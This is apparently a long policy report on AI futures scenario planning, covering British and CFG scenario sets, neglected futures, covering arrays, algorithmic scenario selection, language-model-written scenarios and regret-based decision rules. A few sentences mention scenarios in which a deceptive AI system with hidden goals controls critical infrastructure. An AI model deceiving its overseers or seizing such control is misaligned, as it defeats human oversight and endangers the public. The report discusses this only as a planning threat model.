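The British scenarios also leave out a take-off in 2027 or 2028, which would give a government much less time to prepare. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI reaches its new level from 2029 onwards. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected artificial general intelligence within one to four years of early 2026. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI.

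### Futures cut for relevance

Teams leave out some futures because they decide their readers don't need them. For this reason, CFG cut futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse, even though it considered them plausible. This excludes more futures than it might seem, because of how CFG defines these terms. A model counts as powerful if its developer used more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations to train it, only about twice CFG's estimate for the largest training run of 2024. Misuse counts as large-scale only if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a change of more than 3 percent in an election result.

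The excluded futures therefore include a fairly ordinary one, in which anyone can download a strong model and criminals use it to do serious damage that stays below those thresholds. On its own, the rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. (CFG's shorthand for the rule pairs open-weight models with missing guardrails, which is the opposite of its written explanation. The explanation is presumably what it meant.)

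Neither British set fills this gap. In both, every scenario with the widest possible access scores only 1 or 2 for safety. Open Frontier describes the benefits of open-weight models, including low prices and less dependence on the United States, but they come with serious misuse. A ban on these models will probably look better when tested against either set than it would if one scenario had the benefits without the misuse.

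Sarma and colleagues make a reasonable case for giving priority to challenging scenarios that nobody has prepared for, and they warn against anchoring on comfortable ones. They add that planning for a difficult scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is convincing for something like an emergency response team, which does little harm when nobody needs it, but less so for a ban, which does some harm every year even if the danger never arrives.

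### Dangers judged too unlikely or too distant

Governments may also filter out dangers before anyone writes a scenario about them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead, or that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Part of its evidence is a 2021 House of Lords report, so the details may have changed.

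For AI, the two-year horizon probably matters more than the likelihood threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts now put extreme AI risks well above one in 100,000 a year. But the biggest changes in Take-Off and Transformation Economy begin in 2029, and an assessment made in 2026 would extend only to 2028. Preparations that take three years, such as passing a law and then training people to use it, would start too late.

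The likelihood threshold has a different problem. Officials have no past frequency for events that have never happened, so they have to guess how likely those events are, and the guess decides whether the government plans for them at all. Scenarios are meant to deal with this kind of deep uncertainty, but a likelihood threshold removes the most uncertain cases first.

Mengesha and colleagues also say that Britain's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure, rather than a possible source of sudden crises. The register, which guides emergency planning, therefore has no obvious place for an event like the one in a scenario published by one part of the government, in which a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure.

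### The pull of the last disaster

Recent shocks influence which dangers people think of. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States based its planning for large emergencies on 15 scenarios, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues, who attribute the set to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), argue that it skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism and away from other threats.

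GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported more mixed findings when it reviewed the scenarios in 2005. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, had chosen the scenarios and left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, along with industrial and transport accidents. Officials said that responders already had well-tested ways of handling some of these events, and that others would require nothing beyond what the 15 scenarios already called for. They also said they were less worried about natural disasters because they had so much more experience and data. Some state and local officials questioned the number and plausibility of the attacks in the scenarios.

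The Department of Homeland Security then listed more than 1,600 tasks that the scenarios would require. With state and local responders, it narrowed these to about 300 critical tasks and identified 36 capabilities needed to perform them. GAO found that 30 of the 36 applied to every kind of emergency. So although 80 percent of the scenarios were about terrorism, only 17 percent of the capabilities were specific to it. The bias did less damage than Mengesha and colleagues suggest because the planners asked what responders would have to do, and evacuating a neighbourhood is much the same job after a chemical attack as after a chemical spill.

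The scenario list may still have affected spending. Officials had picked the scenarios without considering how likely each one was, and GAO could not tell how the department would decide which capabilities to fund first. A scenario list can also stay in use after the shock that prompted it has passed. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the mid-2000s scenarios kept shaping the capability list long after the threats had changed.

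It is unclear whether AI planners would be as lucky. Many AI emergencies would require someone to find the responsible company quickly and make it act, so a biased set of scenarios could still lead to some useful preparations. But a government that imagined only cyberattacks would learn little about handling mass unemployment. Paying attention to recent events can also improve a set, as when CFG gave Takeoff a more decentralised ending after DeepSeek released its model.

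### Who was consulted

The American scenarios were mostly about terrorism, probably in part because people who worked in homeland security wrote them. Federal homeland security experts did the analysis, and state and local homeland security representatives reviewed it, according to the *National Planning Scenarios*.

The Government Office for Science consulted more widely for its 2026 scenarios. Thirteen government bodies took part in its workshops, and it names 16 outside experts, including computer scientists, economists and employees of Google DeepMind and IBM. The list includes no trade union and no institution from China, India, Africa or Latin America.

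CFG sought experts on subjects ranging from biotechnology to Chinese AI policy, but every institution in its published list is European or North American. It thanks Beijing-based Concordia AI for contributing several experts, though the list names none of them. CFG acknowledges that some perspectives may be underrepresented and that the time required kept some people from taking part. Two experts, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advised both CFG and the British government, so the two sets of scenarios could miss some of the same futures.

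Members of the public contributed to the first British set only by reacting to scenarios that experts had produced. The Government Office for Science reports that these participants found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Adding members of the public to a panel might therefore introduce different fears, but it would not necessarily lead to more hopeful scenarios.

Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025) argue in *AI for Just Work* that the AI research community has a "monoculture" in how it imagines AI's future, centred on replacing people and raising productivity. They link this to the small and similar group of people who shaped the field. As evidence, they point to a study of 100 highly cited machine-learning papers, which found mostly values such as performance, efficiency and novelty. They would rather start from principles such as designing AI to increase workers' power and letting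 people refuse it.

This argument is about research goals and applies only partly to scenario sets. At one end of the British displacement scale, AI complements workers, as it does in Augmented Growth. But even in that scenario, economic pressure drives adoption, and people stay involved because of laws, social attitudes and shortages of computing power. None of the five scenarios has workers deciding what AI is for. It is hard to know whether a more varied panel would have written such a scenario, because the teams did not compare different panels working from the same brief.

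### Futures that people call neglected

Complaints about neglected futures need checking against existing sets of scenarios. The online brainstorm *60+ Possible Futures* is useful for this because its compiler tried to list every future, down to those they gave a 0.01 percent chance. In 22 of its 73 entries, nobody builds artificial general intelligence, and in ten of those 22 this is because people prevent it. Many entries, such as sabotage by aliens, are too strange or remote for a policy exercise, but others describe choices that governments could face within a few years.

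Several scenario sets include **stagnation**. CFG has Plateau, the OECD has a future in which progress stalls, and the World Economic Forum has Stalled Progress. But the British set, at least, lacks variety among its slow futures. Neither of its two low-capability scenarios has high adoption, high displacement or high cooperation. For example, a country could reorganise its offices around mediocre AI and lose many jobs, but the set has no such scenario.

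The people who use scenarios may neglect slow futures more than the people who write them do. Britain's health department set aside both slow scenarios when it adapted the 2026 set. Mengesha and colleagues built a library of AI crises meant to be as varied as possible, and found that most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. Yet Slow Burn has many problems of its own, including a market crash and hostile states using AI agents to sway voters before elections.

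**A gradual loss of human influence** can more fairly be called neglected. In this future, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until their own judgment no longer counts for much, without any AI system seizing control. The Government Office for Science mentions this in its Transformation Economy scenario, where managers overrule AI less and less, and it expects the trend to continue into the 2030s even if the systems stay secure. But that scenario is mainly about jobs and gives the idea only a few sentences, and in the Take-Off scenario the idea is secondary to an AI with hidden goals.

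One reason may be that a slow loss is hard to turn into an exercise, because the crisis has no clear starting point. Mengesha and colleagues say they preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harms wherever possible, because these make it easier to see when to intervene. That makes sense for emergency planning, but it makes dangers that build up over ten years less likely to be chosen. They did include some intangible harms. In one scenario, about the concentration of power, none of the capabilities they rated turned out to be indispensable, and they suggest that the problem may not call for an emergency response at all.

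Recent scenario sets do include cooperative and defensive futures. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, allies share safety standards and defensive AI prevents most large-scale harm. In Slow Burn, another of the British scenarios, defence generally keeps pace with attackers. CFG has a whole scenario called Diplomacy.

In these sets, though, progress on safety tends to follow a disaster. Dangerous incidents bring countries together in Augmented Growth, and a major AI incident slows development in Diplomacy. *60+ Possible Futures* also includes a future in which people shut down a catastrophic AI and never build another, but it has another in which governments negotiate a treaty because they understand the danger in advance. The British set has no future like the latter. This omission is significant because a government that sees cooperation only after a disaster in the scenarios may conclude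 that trying earlier is pointless.

**Futures seen from outside the United States and China** are missing in a more basic way. The two superpowers nearly always drive events, although the British and CFG scenarios do consider what AI would mean for Britain and Europe. Two of CFG's nine parameters directly concern the rivalry between the United States and China. Even in *60+ Possible Futures*, the only two entries in which a particular country's government ends up ruling the world are about those two countries.

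This focus is defensible when the question is who builds the most powerful AI. The Government Office for Science says that only American or Chinese laboratories have the resources to reach artificial general intelligence within five years. The focus is much harder to defend when the question is how people live with AI. The office's evidence annex mentions India's ambition to lead the Global South and the computing centres being built in the Middle East, but neither has a role in the five narratives. The office suggests that users discuss how someone in another part of the world would read the scenarios, though most users will be British officials.

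## Building the neglected scenarios

Planners can look for missing futures by working through the combinations of outcomes, by searching for the conditions in which a particular plan fails, or by asking different people to write the scenarios. Working through the combinations takes little more than pencil and paper.

### Covering every pair with six scenarios

Take the six British scales and keep only the two ends of each, writing 1 for high and 0 for low. This gives 64 combinations, from 000000 to 111111. Six scenarios are enough to include all 60 pairs of outcomes:

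111111, 111100, 100011, 010010, 001001, 000100

The digits stand, in order, for capability, distribution, security, adoption, displacement and cooperation. The first and fourth digits of each row, which show capability and adoption, are 11, 11, 10, 00, 00 and 01, so all four combinations occur. The same is true of the other 14 pairs of scales.

Five scenarios can't do this. Each scale splits them into a larger group with one outcome and a smaller group with the other. The smaller group must contain two scenarios, because a single scenario would have only one outcome on each of the other scales. For any two scales, the smaller groups must share a scenario, or their outcomes would never occur together. They must also differ, or the two scales would always move together. If the scenarios are A to E, at most four different groups of two can all overlap in this way (AB, AC, AD and AE), so five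 scenarios can cover at most four scales.

Mathematicians call this kind of table a covering array. Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, published the general result in 1973. According to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011), *n* scenarios can cover as many two-valued axes as there are ways to choose half of *n*, rounded up, from *n* − 1 items. That gives four axes for five scenarios, 10 for six and 15 for seven. CFG's nine parameters would need only six scenarios if every pair of outcomes made sense.

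Some pairs don't. Two of the rows above, 100011 and 010010, combine low adoption with high displacement, but AI that few organisations use can hardly replace many workers. Simply deleting those rows would be a mistake, because 100011 is also the only row with high capability and low adoption. It is better to strike the incoherent pair off the list and look for new rows that include the other 59. These do:

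| Row | The future it describes |
|---|---|
| 111111 | Very capable, safe, widely available AI replaces many workers, and governments cooperate |
| 000110 | Mediocre, unsafe AI in few hands still replaces many workers, and governments compete |
| 100100 | Very capable, unsafe AI in few hands spreads through business but mostly helps staff, and governments compete |
| 111000 | Very capable, safe, widely available AI goes largely unused, and governments compete |
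| 010001 | Mediocre, unsafe AI is available to everyone but little used, and governments cooperate |
| 001001 | Mediocre, safe AI in few hands is little used, and governments cooperate |

Several of these scenarios fill gaps in the British set. The first would let a finance ministry test an international tax on AI profits during mass unemployment. In the second, offices cut staff because of mediocre AI.

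But the table has no future in which AI is very capable, unsafe and replacing workers on a large scale, which is the core of Take-Off. A table that covers every pair of outcomes can still miss a combination of three. According to Lawrence and colleagues, covering every triplet on six axes takes 12 scenarios, every group of four takes 21 and every group of five takes 32. Software testers often cover only small groups because there is evidence that most errors come from a few settings interacting. Assuming the same about AI would be risky, because the worst futures seem to require several things to go wrong at once. A team could use the table to find gaps, then add by hand the larger combinations that worry it most.

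### Letting an algorithm choose

A team can rate how well each pair of outcomes fits together instead of labeling it possible or impossible. Seeve and Vilkkumaa have experts rate each pair from −3 to 3, then average the pair ratings within each combination of outcomes. In their example of an electricity company, international competition paired with low customer turnover gets −3. Good ratings for other pairs can offset a bad one, so one harsh judgment doesn't necessarily rule out a surprising future. The drawback is that a future with a real contradiction can also stay in consideration, unless the team rates that pair minus infinity.

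An algorithm then finds the smallest set of scenarios in which every outcome appears at least once, and makes the least consistent scenario as consistent as possible. Covering every outcome is a much weaker requirement than covering every pair of outcomes. With six two-valued axes, the scenarios 111111 and 000000 would satisfy it.

Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which prepares the country for disruptions to essential supplies, used the method in 2017. The project considered ten uncertainties with four possible outcomes each, which makes 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer kept the 10,000 most consistent. The algorithm could have picked four scenarios that covered every outcome, but the organisation wanted five, some with particular outcomes, so the project team chose them using an interactive map of the 10,000. People made the final choice, as in the British and CFG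 projects, but here they could see more of what they were leaving out.

Other algorithms select scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. Tietje's *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (2005) uses a measure of distance between scenarios, and the tool built by Lord and colleagues also maximises diversity. The simplest measure of distance is the number of axes on which two scenarios differ. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that these methods can omit some outcomes. On a five-point scale, for example, an algorithm that maximised the gaps between scores would favour 1s and 5s and might never pick a 3. Distance also doesn't measure importance, since two very different futures may call for the same government response.

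All these methods start with a final state and leave the path to it for someone else to work out. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) starts from the present instead. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want, and which events can happen under which conditions. The software then finds every ending reachable within a limited number of events. It doesn't rank endings by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

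In one test, the software started from relations among six countries on January 1, 2021, and allowed up to five events. It produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. These included all three wars that broke out among the countries in the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time, though anyone who followed the news would have done better. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have influenced the events they allowed. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the production stoppages of January 2024.

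An AI version would need rules about what companies, governments and perhaps AI systems might do. The software could combine these actions in ways the analyst hadn't thought of, but it couldn't add any that the analyst had left out.

### Starting from where a plan fails

Scenario discovery defines scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). The analyst runs a simulation many times under different assumptions and marks the runs in which the policy fails. A statistical algorithm then searches for a few simple conditions that the failures have in common. Researchers in the field call such a set of conditions a "box" (*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, 2025).

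Suppose a government plans to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. It simulates 10,000 futures, and the plan fails in 1,500 of them. The algorithm finds that 1,200 of the failures occur when adoption doubles within two years and wages in other jobs are falling. These two conditions define a box that captures 80 percent of the failures. If 2,000 futures meet both conditions, the plan fails in 60 percent of them. Adding a third condition might raise the failure rate inside the box to 90 percent, but the box would probably capture fewer of the failures and be harder to explain to a minister. *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis* (Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona, 2025) compares the available algorithms on interpretability, flexibility and accuracy, and judges interpretability according to what the analyst wants the results for.

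A big advantage of scenario discovery over a covering array is that every scenario it produces matters to a decision. But it depends heavily on the simulation. If the model assumes that companies adopt AI as soon as it costs less than their staff, no number of runs will reveal a failure caused by slow adoption. The method therefore seems better suited to questions about tax or employment, where economists have usable models, than to questions about AI systems with hidden goals. A team without a model can still ask what would have to be true for a proposed law to fail, then check whether any of its scenarios meets those conditions.

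The futures in which a plan fails may be very similar to one another. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) address this in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* by selecting scenarios that expose a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another.

### Changing the authors

Algorithms can only rearrange the uncertainties people give them, so a team that wants new ones may need to ask new people. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, had 106 people in the United States write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. Each story had to be at least 1,000 characters long and include a setting, characters with goals, and events that led to some impact. The writers then explained why the impact mattered to them. The researchers told the writers not to use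 AI, disabled pasting and had them confirm that they had complied. They also promised an extra $2 to the writers of the best tenth of the stories.

The participants could write about good or bad effects. This improved on the earlier study of AI and the news, in which Kieslich and colleagues asked only about risks and negative impacts and so couldn't have collected a hopeful scenario.

Kieslich and colleagues found that the effects people imagined varied with their social background and their attitudes to AI. They also paid attention to effects that only a few writers mentioned. A search for neglected futures should probably start with those, since an expert panel is more likely to have thought of the common ones already. But a story about one person's chatbot needs much more development before a ministry can test a law against it. Someone, usually an expert, still has to ask what would happen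 if millions of people had the same experience.

Another approach is to write hopeful scenarios deliberately. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two in its *AI Pathways* project because it thought public discussion concentrated on a few futures, often with artificial general intelligence, short timelines or centralised control. In "Tool AI", most of the benefits of AI come from powerful systems that assist people and have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technology independently and prioritise defences. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenarios after interviewing experts and revised them after feedback. The project also posted forecasting questions on Metaculus about milestones in each future, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments.

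Writing the futures out in detail gave critics specific claims to dispute. One reader pointed out that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity for a community, and that growing food under artificial light is inefficient. He was also surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, because only one of 39 respondents to his own survey of an online forum had wanted to ban AI agents. The project team replied that people saw Tool AI mainly as an interim solution. This matters because a ten-year pause before more autonomous AI is a different future from a permanent ban and would need different laws.

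### Scenarios written by language models

Language models make it cheap to write many scenarios. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) argues that its analysis would have been prohibitively expensive at scale without generative AI. Sarma and colleagues had three models draft most of their report on forecasts and scenarios, while people directed the work and checked the facts. However, a large set of scenarios is of little use if they are all much alike.

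Some of the evidence comes from old models. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared the models' scenarios with human ones, and experts couldn't tell them apart. But none of the models made its scenarios for 2030, 2040 and 2050 noticeably different, and GPT-4 used the least varied vocabulary. The human scenarios averaged only about 148 characters, so their style was easy to match, and matching it is little evidence of foresight.

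Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, ran a broader test, collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. This suggests that using several models won't necessarily give a team much more variety.

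Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this overstates the problem. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answered the same request. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. Some of the effect remains, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

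Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but the rest used many other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. The measured diversity reliably increased when the researchers reworded their requests.

Asking a model to write as different people may not make its output as varied as what people produce. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers gave models personas, including some whose first language wasn't English. The output was more varied when those personas wrote in their own languages, but no group of personas reached the human range.

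Most of these tests used metaphors or everyday requests, so they are only indirect evidence about scenarios. Still, a team that repeatedly asks a model for "a scenario about AI in 2030" will probably get similar stories each time. It would be safer to give the model one row of a covering array and ask for a story that fits it, because the row specifies the main ingredients instead of leaving them to the model. The team would still have to check the story against the row, since the model may change an awkward outcome to make the story easier to write.

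### A worked case: very capable AI with low adoption

Row 111000 describes AI that is very capable, safe and widely available but little used, while governments compete. Since even a score of 1 on the British adoption scale means widespread use, "little used" can't mean that people ignore AI. It has to mean that organisations rarely let AI finish a job on its own. The writer then needs something strong enough to hold companies back when they could save money. Here is one attempt:

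> **Idle Capacity**
>
> By 2028, several companies sell AI that can do almost any desk job for weeks at a time, and anyone can download a version nearly as good. The systems pass every safety test. Then a British hospital loses a court case over a patient whom an AI system sent home too early. The system's record is better than the doctors', but the judge finds that no qualified person checked the decision. Insurers stop covering unchecked AI decisions, and banks, councils and law firms soon require checks on everything. Checking takes almost as long as doing the work. In 2029 most office workers use AI daily for drafts and searches, but fewer than one organisation in 20 lets it complete a task alone. Talks on international liability rules collapse, so suppliers face different requirements in every country. Unemployment hardly changes, and the Treasury, which had counted on an AI boom, faces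 a budget shortfall. Then Denmark makes developers, rather than users, liable for AI mistakes. Danish hospitals clear their waiting lists by the summer of 2030, and British voters want to know why theirs haven't. Parliament prepares a similar law. The technology has been ready for two years, so employers can adopt it as soon as the law passes, and officials realise that job losses they had expected to spread over a decade could arrive in a few months.

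AI researchers' forecasts give some support to the idea of a long delay between capability and use. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the median for machines outperforming people at every task. The gap may partly reflect how respondents interpreted the questions, since different wordings of the same question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

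The weakest part of the story is that insurers and courts slow companies' adoption of AI in so many countries at once. A critic could reasonably object that some government would allow faster adoption in 2028, and the author would then have to explain why none did or accept a shorter delay. The ending is more convincing, because the barriers to adoption could disappear suddenly, and a government that had taken low unemployment as a sign of safety would have little time to react.

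### Whether to include neglected scenarios

The basic argument for including neglected futures is that every team has blind spots, and a team can't find a plan's weaknesses in a future it doesn't test. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that planning under deep uncertainty has to allow for the whole range of possible outcomes, not just the most likely forecast.

The blind spots are worse if everyone shares them. A government surprised by slow adoption could copy the plans of one that had prepared for it, but if they had all worked from similar scenarios, there would be no plan to copy. This is a realistic worry for AI, because the British and CFG teams shared advisers, and future teams may ask similar language models for help.

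A scenario is also cheap insurance. Suppose it costs £50,000 to write a scenario and test plans against it, and there is a 1 percent chance of something similar happening. If having thought about it would then save £20 million, the expected benefit is £200,000, four times the cost. The £20 million saving is doubtful because it depends on a government handling a future better for having thought about it. And if the scenario leads to new staff or equipment, the total cost will be far more than £50,000.

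A team could write endless stories about neglected futures, but with a covering array it needs very few to include every pair of outcomes on its chosen axes. Limiting the axes is harder, because anyone can propose another uncertainty and the mathematics can't determine which ones matter.

Another objection is that extra scenarios leave less attention for each one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that people have difficulty comparing many scenarios at once, and Britain's health department used only three of the five it was given. Carlsen and Talebian found that the existing scenario sets they assessed were already fairly diverse, and suggested that covering more futures may also add redundancy. A good way to meet this objection is to replace an existing scenario instead of adding one.

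The most serious objection is that people will use neglected scenarios to present advocacy as foresight. Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term "d/acc", contributed to the d/acc scenario, so it should not be treated as a neutral exploration. Leaving futures out can also favour a policy. For example, every British scenario with very wide access to AI also has poor safety. Excluding hopeful scenarios therefore wouldn't make a set neutral. It would help more if authors disclosed which future they wanted, described who loses in it, and let an opponent write how it could go wrong.

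### A rule for admission

Giving priority to challenging scenarios, as Sarma and colleagues recommend, would count against the future with open-weight models and little misuse. A more usable rule would admit a neglected scenario if it meets four conditions:

1. Its author can describe a path from today, and specialists in each step don't consider that step impossible.
2. At least one plan under discussion performs differently in it than in the existing scenarios.
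3. The author has said whether the scenario is a hope, a fear or an exploration.
4. It is worth more to the user than the scenario it would replace.

Sabotage by aliens fails the first condition. Tool AI could pass if it specified whether the limits on AI agents were temporary or permanent, since the two would need very different laws to enforce them.

Idle Capacity seems to pass the first three. Adding it as a sixth British scenario would raise the number of pairs of outcomes in the set from 34 to 43. If the office wanted to stay at five, dropping Transformation Economy would lose the fewest pairs, leaving 41. But Transformation Economy is the only scenario in the set in which safe AI causes mass unemployment, so a labour ministry would probably rather drop one of the others.

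## From scenarios to actions

To act on a set of scenarios, officials have to start from a decision they face, such as whether hospitals should buy all their AI from one company, and work out how each option would fare in each future. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises to do this with its 2026 scenarios: stress testing, backcasting and testing against shocks.

### Three exercises for policymakers

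The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) describes a stress test for policy options that takes about two hours. An organiser spends 20 minutes introducing the scenarios and 10 introducing the options. Participants then split into groups. Each group takes one scenario and has an hour to label every option as robust, redundant or in need of modification in it. In the last half hour, they put the labels in a table and discuss them. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none needs rethinking. If an option works in only some, officials can adapt it or keep it as a contingency plan.

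The groups may not change a scenario to make a policy look better. This rule is sensible because, according to the toolkit, people are likely to be defensive about policies they favour. But the toolkit recommends at most 16 participants, which leaves about three people per group if there are five scenarios. If a policy passes in Slow Burn and fails in Take-Off, that may just be because the Take-Off group included a sceptic. Having a second group judge each scenario would help show whether this had happened. The toolkit calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and says that a complex policy may need several.

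In backcasting, participants choose a future they want and work back to the present. The toolkit allows four to five hours over two workshops. Participants list the differences between today and the preferred future, put the necessary changes on a timeline, and separate the changes they control from those they can only influence. This lets them consider new government action, which the British scenarios leave out.

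Suppose officials want the shared safety standards in Augmented Growth to be working by 2030. Inspectors might have to start in 2029, so Parliament would have to pass a law in 2028, and allies would have to agree on the standards in 2027. The agreement with allies is the most urgent step because it has to come first, but it is also the step Britain controls least.

The shock test asks what would happen if something officials rely on turned out to be wrong. The Government Office for Science gives three examples:

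- **A policy fails.** Government and the leading laboratories agree on safety checks, but nobody can check a general system across all its uses.
- **A trend stops.** The big technology companies fall behind the best AI systems and don't catch up.
- **Something unexpected happens.** Every country supports the same safety standards.

It is useful to include good news, as in the last example, because a government with no proposal ready could miss a brief chance to get an agreement.

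Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for its own use. It compared what each would mean for staff, patients and equity, among other things. It also interviewed people including clinicians, regulators and academics, then used the interviews to refine the scenarios. The published account doesn't name any policy that the department changed.

### How one scenario can decide a policy

Labels such as "robust" and "modify" don't record how badly a policy fails, so analysts often use scores instead. In an invented example, a government is choosing how its hospitals buy AI. Under option A, they all use the best American system. Under option B, they use several weaker systems that they run on their own computers. Analysts score how well the hospitals would function, out of 10.

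| | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Price rise | Access cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A: one American system** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| **Option B: several local systems** | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Suppose the team has written only the first three scenarios. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. Option A has regrets of 0, 0 and 1, and option B has regrets of 2, 2 and 0. Under a cautious rule called minimax regret, the team picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It would pick A, because A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 2.

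In the fourth scenario, which has no counterpart in the British set, the United States cuts off access to its AI. Option A's regret there is 5, and option B's is 0. With this scenario added, the largest regrets are 5 for A and 2 for B, so B is the choice under the rule.

Expected value, the average score weighted by probability, is less sensitive to the new scenario. If the cut-off has probability *p* and the other three scenarios share the rest equally, the expected scores are:

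- Option A: (1 − *p*) × 22/3 + *p*
- Option B: (1 − *p*) × 19/3 + 6*p*

If the cut-off has probability *p*, A's expected lead over B is 1 − 6*p*, so B is better on average only if *p* is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. Minimax regret selects B even if *p* is one in a million.

Leaving out a scenario can therefore determine which policy a team recommends. A team that never thought of the cut-off would recommend A in good faith, and its stress test would seem to support the choice.

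A scenario added to favor one option can also decide a policy. A company that sells local systems can make B win by adding a single scenario, however far-fetched, in which A scores more than two points below B. Supporters of A can then add a scenario in which A scores 9 and B scores 3, which raises B's largest regret to 6 and makes A win again. Sarma and colleagues give a related warning that planning for the worst, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending.

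Another, stranger weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option hardly anyone would choose can reverse the ranking of two others. For example, adding an option C that scores 1, 1 and 10 in the first three scenarios raises the best available score in the price-rise scenario from 7 to 10. The largest regrets become 4 for A, 3 for B and 7 for C, so B now ranks above A, although neither option's scores have changed.

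Officials can guard against this by publishing the whole table and the probability at which the choice switches. Critics can then argue about whether the chance of a cut-off is above one in six. If informed people's estimates range from 1 to 40 percent, choosing by regret is reasonable, provided the scenario was included on its merits.

They can also look for a better option. Suppose the hospitals buy the American system but keep a weaker one on standby, and this scores 7, 7, 6 and 5. Its regret is 1 in each scenario, so it ranks above both A and B under minimax regret. It isn't the best choice in any scenario, which is typical of a robust option.

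### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, turns this kind of improvement into a routine. After analysts use scenario discovery to find the conditions in which a plan fails, they revise the plan to handle them, rerun the simulations and show decision makers each version's tradeoffs. People may then be able to agree on a plan even if they disagree about how likely those conditions are.

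Even thousands of simulations can leave scenarios out. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that analyses make implicit assumptions about how far each uncertain factor could vary and whether the factors are independent, even when some planners call them "scenario-neutral" because they assign no likelihoods to the futures. If no simulated future allows for a cut-off, the hospitals' plan will pass all of them.

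It is less clear how often the choice of scenarios changes a real decision. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a standard hypothetical case in which a town releases pollution into a lake and five quantities are uncertain, including how quickly the lake clears pollution naturally. The researchers evaluated the same pollution plans with different sets of scenarios. The plans' robustness scores changed a lot, but their ranking changed relatively little, so the town would probably have made a similar choice whichever set it used.

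Other cases are less reassuring. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier study of airport planning in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but lost to it when they covered a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined a reservoir in Tanzania and found that the most robust designs differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios was used.

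AI planning is probably closer to the airport case. The lake scenarios all assigned values to the same five quantities, whereas AI scenario sets differ in which uncertainties they include. AI scenario sets are also much smaller. In water planning, sets of narrative scenarios usually have three to nine members, while simulation studies use roughly 100 to 15,000. Adding or dropping one scenario has a much larger effect when there are only five.

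### Signposts and triggers

A government can sometimes make different plans for different futures. It could buy the American system now and agree to move to local ones if the United States starts to restrict exports. The export rules would be the signpost. A trigger is the point at which a signpost prompts a review or a planned action, such as the first restriction that affects an ally.

In a 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around one date. For example, if credible forecasts for artificial general intelligence run from 2027 to 2050, agencies should work out what they would do if it came early and what they would do if it came late. They also recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a different investment policy would change the expected date.

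The report recommends concrete, observable triggers. For example, officials should reconsider plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Different policies need different signposts. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in pre-release tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Employment policy can respond to job losses and wages. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is costly.

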